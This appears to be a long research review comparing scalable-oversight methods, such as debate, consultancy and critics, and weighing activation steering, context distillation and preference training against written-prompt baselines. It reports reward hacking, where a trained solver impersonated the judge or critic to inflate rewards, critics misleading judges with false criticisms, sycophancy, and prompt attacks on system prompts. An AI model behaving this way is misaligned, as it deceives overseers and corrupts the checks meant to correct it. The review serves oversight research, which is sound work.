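If the strong model is usually right, any form of supervision should beat simply trusting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, built this baseline into an experiment with 192 people. Each person answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which is close to double consultancy.

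| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before any help (all participants) | 55% |
| People who questioned the chatbot | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The chatbot's own answers | 75% |

The arguments and the chatbot together look like an 18-point gain over unaided people, but copying the chatbot's answers would have scored 75%. The 4-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the chatbot, and in an unplanned analysis they were more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Kenton and colleagues' model judges showed a similar pattern, so hearing the other side probably helps judges catch errors, at least when nobody tells them which cases are errors.

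More time did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 people each worked through 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and half also saw the model's suggestions for checking it. The people who saw the suggestions scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%.

### Scoring the incentive to be honest

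Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. With today's models, a judge who simply accepted whatever answer the model chose would score very well, although this involves no supervision. They also regard random consultancy as a poor control, because debate's advantage over it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

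Their alternative measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. Let $p_{\top}$ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it. Let $p_{\bot}$ be the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that instead. The agent score difference is

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$$

A positive score means that honesty pays. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, however, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side a given model takes, so they do add up to 1. Here are three cases, using natural logarithms:

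| Case | $p_{\top}$ | $p_{\bot}$ | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes whatever the model argues | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Debate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 |

In the consultancy row, the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 after an honest argument and 0.4 after a dishonest one, or 0.6 on average. The judge in the debate row also gives it 0.6. The two would tie on an accuracy-style score, but the debate gives the model a stronger incentive to be honest. The gullible judge in the first row gives the model no incentive to be honest, even if the model happens to choose correct answers.

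The measure also allows a comparison with direct answering. If a judge ignores the model and gives the true answer a probability of 0.55, the ASD is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, because the model scores higher when it agrees with what the judge already believes.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, using a version of the score that avoids infinite values. Some of the debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than both direct answering and a condition in which the judge read a single one-sided argument without asking questions. Questioning the consultant may have made this judge easier to mislead. With 100 questions and one small judge, the experiment is only a demonstration. It also relies on current models to imitate a dishonest model when told to, and a really dishonest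 model might be better at deceiving the judge.

### When a critic helps

These results don't explain why debate helps some judges and not others when nothing is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a simpler format. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to defend a position it judges to be false. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

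They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for "correct" verdicts and another for "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 for "correct" combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never identifies a wrong solution. They tested judges on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the task is to work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids.

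| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

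In these pairings, the critic helped only when it could classify solutions as right or wrong better than the judge could unaided. Being better at solving the problems was not enough, since the last pairing has a wider gap in solving ability than the first but gained nothing. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so it had nothing useful to tell the judge. Those two judges also checked solutions less often when they had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in only 16% to 31% with one.

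Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. Where debate helped, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. Someone who adopted the critic's verdict without reading the argument would therefore have done about as well. The critics were free to say what they believed, so the experiment did not test the case where a critic might lie and a judge is more necessary.

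Errors in the answer key can also distort the result. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of incorrect solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. Their automated check flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. A critic can truthfully point out that good code will fail a broken test, so a bad answer key affects debate more than it affects consultancy.

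### The judge's prompt and strength

The 14.0-point gain in the first row shrinks a lot when the comparison condition is improved. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. The judge sometimes invented counterexamples that contained arithmetic errors and rejected good solutions because of them, so the researchers removed both instructions. They also tried a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, on the same transcripts.

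| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 (not significant) |

Between the first row and the last, consultancy's score improves by 13 points while debate's hardly changes. With the original judge, about half of the 14.0-point gap therefore came from a prompt that handicapped consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

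The two lower rows should be read differently. A stronger judge removes most of the need for debate, but that judge is as capable as the debaters, and debate is meant to help when no such judge exists. Developers can always rewrite a prompt, but they may not have a better judge. I would therefore count the prompt correction against debate and treat the judge's strength as a condition on when debate is useful.

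A simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every format, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts that the software could not read. Debate had no significant benefit for that pairing under either prompt. The researchers did not repeat the prompt comparison on the puzzles, so the 14.0- and 15.7-point gains there may also depend partly on the prompt.

### What the extra speeches are worth

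Debate uses more computation than consultancy because a second model has to read the solution and write about it. Elasky and colleagues measured the value of the later speeches by showing the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge's verdicts agreed with those from the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable. On the code problems with the original prompt and judge, the short version scored 84.6% and the full debate 83.3%. A developer who wants one verdict per answer can therefore use a single critique and skip the rebuttals. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues, who found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one.

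A critique requires an extra model call, and the same computation might help in some other form. To test this, Elasky and colleagues ran double consultancy, in which two consultants independently solve the problem and each defends their own answer.

| Debaters and judge | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 69.5% | 71.7% | +2.1 points (p = 0.24) |
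| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 63.8% | −5.6 points (p = 0.003) |

So a second consultant made no detectable difference for one pairing and made the judge worse for the other. The researchers take this as evidence that debate's gain does not come from computation. The evidence is useful but supports a narrower claim, because the test compares double consultancy with single consultancy and not directly with debate. It also covers only code, while two of the three large gains were on puzzles. Debate had no benefit for the second pairing, so only the first row is relevant to explaining a gain.

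In that first row, double consultancy still scores about 12 points below debate, so extra advocacy is unlikely to explain the gain on code. But the simpler prompt raised single consultancy by 8 points without using more compute, so the control would be stronger if both consultancies used it. Another way to use the critic's compute would be to apply self-consistency to the judge's verdicts, which would test whether the judge needs a critic or just more attempts.

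### Two consultants who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that models cooperate instead of competing. Two different models answer a question. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, identifies the points on which they conflict and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge gives the final answer. The tests used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first.

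| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the better of the two models | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate did no better than the 50% a judge would score by guessing between the two answers. Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy by only 5.1 points. The other 7.8 points arise because these judges did worse with debate than with double consultancy. Across the 12 combinations of questions, models and judge, debate beat double consultancy in four and disagreement resolution beat it in nine. For one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, double consultancy had the highest average of any method.

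The last row also calls for caution because one model in each pair was right on nearly two thirds of the questions, so the judge could have done well by always trusting that model. To reduce this advantage, Jiang and colleagues selected a subset in which each model was right about half the time. On that subset, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, but they did not report results for double consultancy.

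The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The result therefore depends on whether the models converge on the truth, much as in multi-agent debate, and the judge offers almost no protection when they agree on a mistake. Jiang and colleagues assume honest models and say that both methods are vulnerable otherwise. They also controlled compute only loosely. Both methods were limited to five turns, but debaters had a 150-word limit per argument, while the cooperating models wrote structured lists of reasons and conflicts.

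Judge strength also mattered here. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for stronger ones. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that debate works best for judges of middling strength, since Gemma 7B could not use the arguments and Qwen3.5-122B hardly needed them.

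### What each study held equal

| Study | Did the judge see what the debaters saw? | Hardest comparison for debate | Control on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | No, the story was hidden | Judge with the text | Equal transcript length and best-of-16 sampling |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | On six of nine tasks | Judge with the text, direct answering, open consultancy | Equal rounds; fewer rounds or samples made little difference |
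| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Yes, but some debaters had a calculator | Direct answering, scored by incentive | Tested two numbers of turns |
| Recchia and colleagues (no full debate) | Yes, though people lacked the chatbot's knowledge | Copying the chatbot's answer | None on the length of conversations |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes | Consultancy with a better prompt or judge | Double consultancy, on code only |
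| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Double consultancy | Equal limit on turns, but not on length |

Debate outperformed random consultancy wherever researchers compared them, but its advantage over stronger comparisons is smaller and less consistent. Elasky and colleagues reported the clearest gains with equal access, finding that a better-informed critic helped a judge who was willing to check its claims.

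### Debate as a training method

Supporters of debate can reasonably reply that the weak results come from models that weren't trained to debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models, and the theoretical case for honest arguments applies only once training has taught the debaters to play well. The experiments above prompt existing models to argue. Selecting persuasive arguments with best-of-N sampling is only a rough substitute for training. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that their results might not carry over to training.

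In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared debate training with a baseline that used the same starting model, judge and problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and its approval was the reward. In debate training, the model being trained also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was $r$, the fraction of eight judge verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$.

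The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was similar, at 74.7% for debate and 72.6% for the baseline. A model rewarded according to the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. The researchers consider the stability more important than the 2-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training the baseline.

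This experiment is not matched for compute, because debate took more training steps to reach its peak and used half of each batch to train the critic. More steps would not have helped the baseline, whose accuracy was already falling. But the debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which could explain some of the delay before the model exploited the judge. A baseline with the same learning rate as debate, and with the critic's compute used for longer reasoning by the judge, would separate the effect of debate from those of learning rate and compute.

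Training also changed some conclusions about which parts of debate help. Rebuttals had made no difference to the verdicts of Elasky and colleagues' judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found no benefit from adding a rebuttal with their standard judge, but when they weakened the judge, a rebuttal kept it reliable for longer and improved the solver's accuracy. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline, although untrained critics had helped Elasky and colleagues' judges. An experiment that only prompts its debaters can therefore mislead researchers about which parts of a training method matter.

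Debate training can fail too. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms. Both teams used mathematics problems with known answers, where false criticisms are easier to expose than on the open-ended questions for which developers most need debate.

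## Activation steering against a written prompt

Training a model to debate changes its weights. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state while it writes. For every token a language model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers find a vector associated with some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and add it to the activations at one or more layers:

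$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ points towards refusal, a positive $\alpha$ makes refusals more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

Researchers usually compute $v$ as a difference in means. For refusal, as *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes, they run the model on prompts that it refuses and prompts that it answers. They record the activation at the last token of each prompt, average each group, and subtract the answered average from the refused one. Real activations have thousands of entries, but in an example with two, if the refused prompts average (3, 1) and the answered ones (1, 2), then $v$ is (2, −1). With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), which is closer to the refusal average. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Playing Devil's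 Advocate* (2026) averages activations on sycophantic and honest answers to the same questions. Other researchers train a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise the behaviour from activations, and use its weights as $v$.

Instead of steering a model, a developer could write an instruction such as "If the user objects to a correct answer, keep it." This takes a minute and requires no labelled examples or access to the model's internals. Like steering, the instruction changes the model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) subtracted a model's activations without an instruction from its activations with one, and treated the difference as the vector that the instruction adds. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. An experiment that compares a steered model only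 with an unsteered one therefore can't show whether steering does anything that a written instruction would not.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered at two layers of each model and used 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break activations down into thousands of directions, each usable as a steering vector. One label covers terms related to programming errors.

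The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response. GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction.

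| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes small edits to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (steering vector learned from examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |

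These figures average the two layers of each model. On the smaller model, the prompt tied with the best fine-tuning method. On the larger model, the prompt scored 0.30 higher than that method, and the difference-in-means vector scored less than a quarter as much as the prompt. With every steering method, increasing the steering strength made the responses less relevant to the instruction.

Steering did worse than prompting even though it received more tuning. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, kept the best and tested it on five others. For the prompting arm, GPT-4o-mini wrote one prompt per concept, which nobody revised. Prompting did have the advantage that a stronger model wrote the prompts, which could include worked examples. A larger limitation is that AxBench does not test safety. Its prompts instruct the model to mention a concept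 even when it is out of place, and a vector that does this badly might still prevent sycophancy well.

### Replies and better steering methods

Supporters of sparse autoencoders replied that AxBench had picked the wrong directions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected directions by their effect on the model's output, instead of by the text that activates them, and nearly tripled the SAE score on Gemma-2-9B. Tripling the original 0.19 at layer 20 gives about 0.57, which is competitive with other steering methods but only about half the prompt's 1.08 at that layer. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose and name the directions and came close to the LoRA score, which was itself well below the prompt's.

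Better training narrowed the gap further. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, a training objective that uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A single vector trained this way scored 0.89 at layer 20 of the 9B model, up from 0.63 for ReFT-r1.

Heyman and Vandeputte then overtook the prompt by imitating it. Their method chooses a strength for each token:

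$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,v$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method can leave activations at some tokens unchanged. The method learns $w$, $b$ and $v$ at every layer by matching the steered activations to those of the same model when given a prompt. At layer 20, the method scored 0.871 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for the prompt, and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075 for the prompt.

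The prompt scores in that comparison are the original ones from AxBench. Researchers had spent more than a year improving steering by then, while the prompts were still GPT-4o-mini's first attempts. Steering leads by only 4% on the 9B model, and a little work on the prompts might erase that lead. Its lead is larger on the 2B model, but the steered responses were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

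### Sycophancy, refusal and lies

The clearest advantage for steering over a written prompt on a safety behaviour comes from Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked a model factual questions from TruthfulQA, then objected to its answers with phrases such as "are you sure?" They measured sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones. They compared steering a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with using a short system prompt that told the model to stay truthful.

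| Llama 3.2 3B | First answer correct | Correct after the objection | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.8% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Prompt | 58.5% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Steering | 51.2% | 49.3% | 25.0% |

Steering halved the sycophancy rate and brought it 12.5 points below the prompt's. A random vector in the same heads left accuracy after the objection at 39.0%, so the vector's direction mattered. But the percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would make the sycophancy rates 36 out of 96 for the prompted model and 21 out of 84 for the steered model. The gap would then be less than two standard errors. By these counts, the prompted model kept 60 correct answers and the steered model kept 63, so much of the difference in rates arises because the prompted model had more correct answers to lose.

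Genadi and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly. They searched over the number of heads and the strength for steering, but used only one prompt, which asked for truthfulness in general. An instruction about how to handle objections would be a stronger baseline. On Gemma-3 4B, steering had a clearer lead in accuracy after the objection, with 53.6% against 48.1% for the prompt, although the prompt again gave more correct first answers.

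The effect of steering against sycophancy also depends on where in the model researchers intervene. Genadi and colleagues got weak results from the residual stream, the main channel that carries activations from layer to layer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no usable direction for controlling whether the models give in to users.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested steering models towards sycophancy, evil and hallucination. They adjusted the strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text, so that steering could not score well by producing gibberish full of the target trait. On average, their best method scored 1 point above the prompt on each of two Llama models and 12 points above it on Qwen2.5-7B. A plain difference-in-means vector at one layer scored less than half as high as the prompt on all three models. Causing a bad trait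 is a different task from preventing one, so these results are only indirect evidence about safety.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal vectors generally made models refuse requests they would otherwise have accepted, though the size of the effect varied a lot between model families. To credit the vectors with better safety, however, researchers would have to compare steering with a prompt at equal rates of wrongly refused requests.

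Steering may have a more durable advantage when users attack the instruction. A user can tell a chatbot to ignore its system prompt but has no direct way to remove a steering vector. When the task was to keep a concept out of responses, steering with RePS withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated a written instruction. Testing only on ordinary questions would not show this benefit.

Prompting is also a strong baseline for trained safety tools. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to recognise lies by other models. On kinds of lies unlike those in training, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors.

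### A fair prompt control

A fair comparison first requires equal effort on steering and prompting. If a team tries 14 steering strengths and keeps the best, it should also try 14 prompts on the same development questions and keep the best. The prompts should describe the behaviour that the vector targets as precisely as the labelled examples do.

Researchers should also test several wordings of the prompt and report the spread. Suppose five reasonable prompts give attack success rates of 14%, 18%, 20%, 23% and 30%, and steering gives 17%. A team that tested only one of these prompts could report anything from a 13-point win for steering to a 3-point loss. Testing all five shows that steering beats every prompt except the best one.

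Finally, researchers should run the method both with and without the prompt, and keep the wording identical in both arms. This takes four systems. Here are invented attack success rates for them:

| | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40% | 22% |
| Steering | 25% | 19% |

Comparing the bottom right with the top left gives a package gain of 21 points. Steering lowers attack success by 15 points when there is no prompt, but by only 3 when there is one. The two methods mostly stop the same attacks, and the overlap is

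$$(40-25)-(22-19) = 12 \text{ points}$$

The 15-point and 3-point differences are both method effects, because each compares two systems with the same prompt. A developer whose chatbot already has a good system prompt should expect steering to make the 3-point difference. A developer who wants only one of the two should choose the prompt, which gives 22% on its own, compared with 25% for steering alone.

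Heyman and Vandeputte ran this design on a test of formatting instructions, such as writing a response in a set number of sections. In the "neither" column the model never received the instruction in any form. The scores are the share of responses that followed it, for one version of their method that steers a single layer:

| Model | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both | Gain from steering on top of the prompt |
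|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 62.8% | 72.5% | 89.8% | 17.3 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 54.9% | 66.8% | 83.2% | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 85.5% | 23.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 93.1% | 7.4 |

On Gemma-2-9B, the measured improvement from steering is 55 points without the prompt and 7 points with it. Steering still helps when added to the prompt, and the gains are large for the other three models. Some of these gains came with drawbacks. On Mistral-7B, adding steering to the prompt lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

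### Training a prompt into the weights

Prompts were a baseline for alignment before most of these methods existed. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant in front of each user's request. Two of the researchers wrote the 4,600 words in an ad hoc way, before building any of their tests. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Even so, the prompt improved the models' choices on questions about harm and made their text less toxic, and the benefits grew with model size. (The similar prompt in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment did little against determined human attackers.)

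A long prompt takes up space and computation in every conversation, so Askell and colleagues trained its effect into the model. They called this context distillation. They ran the original model on ordinary text $X$ with the prompt $C$ in front, recorded the probabilities it gave to each next token, and fine-tuned a copy to give the same probabilities without the prompt. The loss is the KL divergence between the two:

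$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

The loss reaches zero when the new model without the prompt behaves exactly like the old model with the prompt. Fine-tuning directly on the text of the prompt has a different effect. For example, a model given the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning a model on that list only makes it assign a higher probability to such lists, and does not make it start its next text at 64.

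The distilled models were about as non-toxic as the prompted ones. People comparing the two in conversation preferred the prompted models about 53% of the time, so training kept nearly all of the prompt's effect.

Comparing the distilled model with the original, both without a prompt, would therefore show a real safety gain from training. Yet the 14 conversations supplied all the new information about how to behave. The same could be true of any training method whose examples come from a prompted model, which is a common way to generate safety data. Researchers can check by comparing the trained model with the original model given that prompt. If the scores match, training has reduced the compute needed to get the prompt's effect at inference and perhaps made that effect harder to remove, but it has not made the model behave better than the prompt did.

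A written prompt probably gets harder to beat as models grow. Askell and colleagues' prompt made small models worse at writing code but helped the two largest, and AxBench's prompts scored 50% higher on the 9B model than on the 2B. Most published steering experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, where prompts are weakest.

### When the format changes the score

A prompt control can also fail because the two arms present the test questions differently. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much this matters by running six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. A scaffold is software that wraps a model in extra steps, such as tool use or a second call that reviews the first answer. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis in advance and analysed 60,112 answers.

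| Setting | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% |
| ReAct (the model reasons and can call simple tools) | 75.1% |
| Answer, then review by a critic | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce (the model splits the task, and separate calls handle the parts) | 68.6% |

Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, while the effects of the other two were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The effects differed greatly between models. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

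Much of the map-reduce loss occurred because the question changed. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the calls that handled the parts usually didn't receive the answer options. Restoring the options on 200 questions recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% in multiple choice and 53.3% in open-ended form. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 leading in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus) and Opus leading in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences between formats also include the effect of changing the scorer.

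The scoring can matter as much as the format. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a 16.2-point gap between the multiple-choice and open-ended formats on BBQ, a social bias benchmark. The revised paper reports a gap of 4.8 points, because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%.

Gringras also varied the wording of the review step while keeping the number of calls the same. Compared with a neutral review, an aggressive instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. It pushed models to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer. An instruction to look for common misconceptions raised scores on TruthfulQA. If a team adds a critic to its system and a safety score changes, the change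 may come from the critic's prompt. Gringras acknowledges that the main experiment can't separate the effect of a scaffold from that of its prompts, because each scaffold came with its own internal prompts.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that a steering strength calibrated in single-turn chat can be substantially wrong once the model works as an agent. If a team tests an agent with a strength chosen in chat, steering could perform worse than a prompt only because the strength was wrong for agents. A fair comparison requires tuning both the steering strength and the prompt in the setting being tested.

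## Preference training: the data against the algorithm

Papers on preference training usually test each new algorithm on their own choice of base model, dataset and benchmarks, as Li (2026) complains in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* A better safety score could then be due to the data instead of the algorithm. Most comparisons involve two algorithms, PPO and DPO. Both learn from records that contain a prompt, an answer a labeller preferred and an answer the labeller rejected.

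### PPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. The language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then answers the next batch.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. Its derivation, which Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, starts from the usual RLHF goal of maximising reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The model that does this perfectly gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

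$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Every language model therefore implies a reward function. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference in rewards, so the term cancels. With $y_c$ for the preferred answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the DPO loss is

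$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in brackets is 0.139 for $\beta = 0.1$, and the loss falls to 0.626.

DPO takes much less compute than PPO because it doesn't require training a reward model or generating answers during training. But DPO learns only from answers already in the dataset, while PPO learns from new ones generated during training. Switching from one to the other therefore changes the training answers as well as the loss.

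### Changing one factor at a time

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of four ingredients of preference training. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and scored every version on the same 11 benchmarks. TruthfulQA measured truthfulness. The safety score combined ToxiGen, which measures toxic text, with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

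"Unpacking DPO and PPO" first trained the model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. It then trained the model with both DPO and PPO on each of five of those datasets, with the larger ones cut to 60,908 pairs. Finally, it kept PPO and the UltraFeedback dataset fixed and changed first the reward model, then the prompts that the model answers during PPO.

| Factor changed | Average of all tests | Truthfulness | Safety |
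|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 56.8 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| Preference data, lowest to highest of 14 sets | 51.5 to 61.0 | 54.7 to 69.3 | 58.1 to 93.1 |
| DPO to PPO, mean over five sets | +0.7 | −2.5 | +2.3 |
| Reward model, 13B to 70B parameters | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Prompts, with more mathematics and code (70B reward model) | −0.4 | −1.3 | +0.8 |

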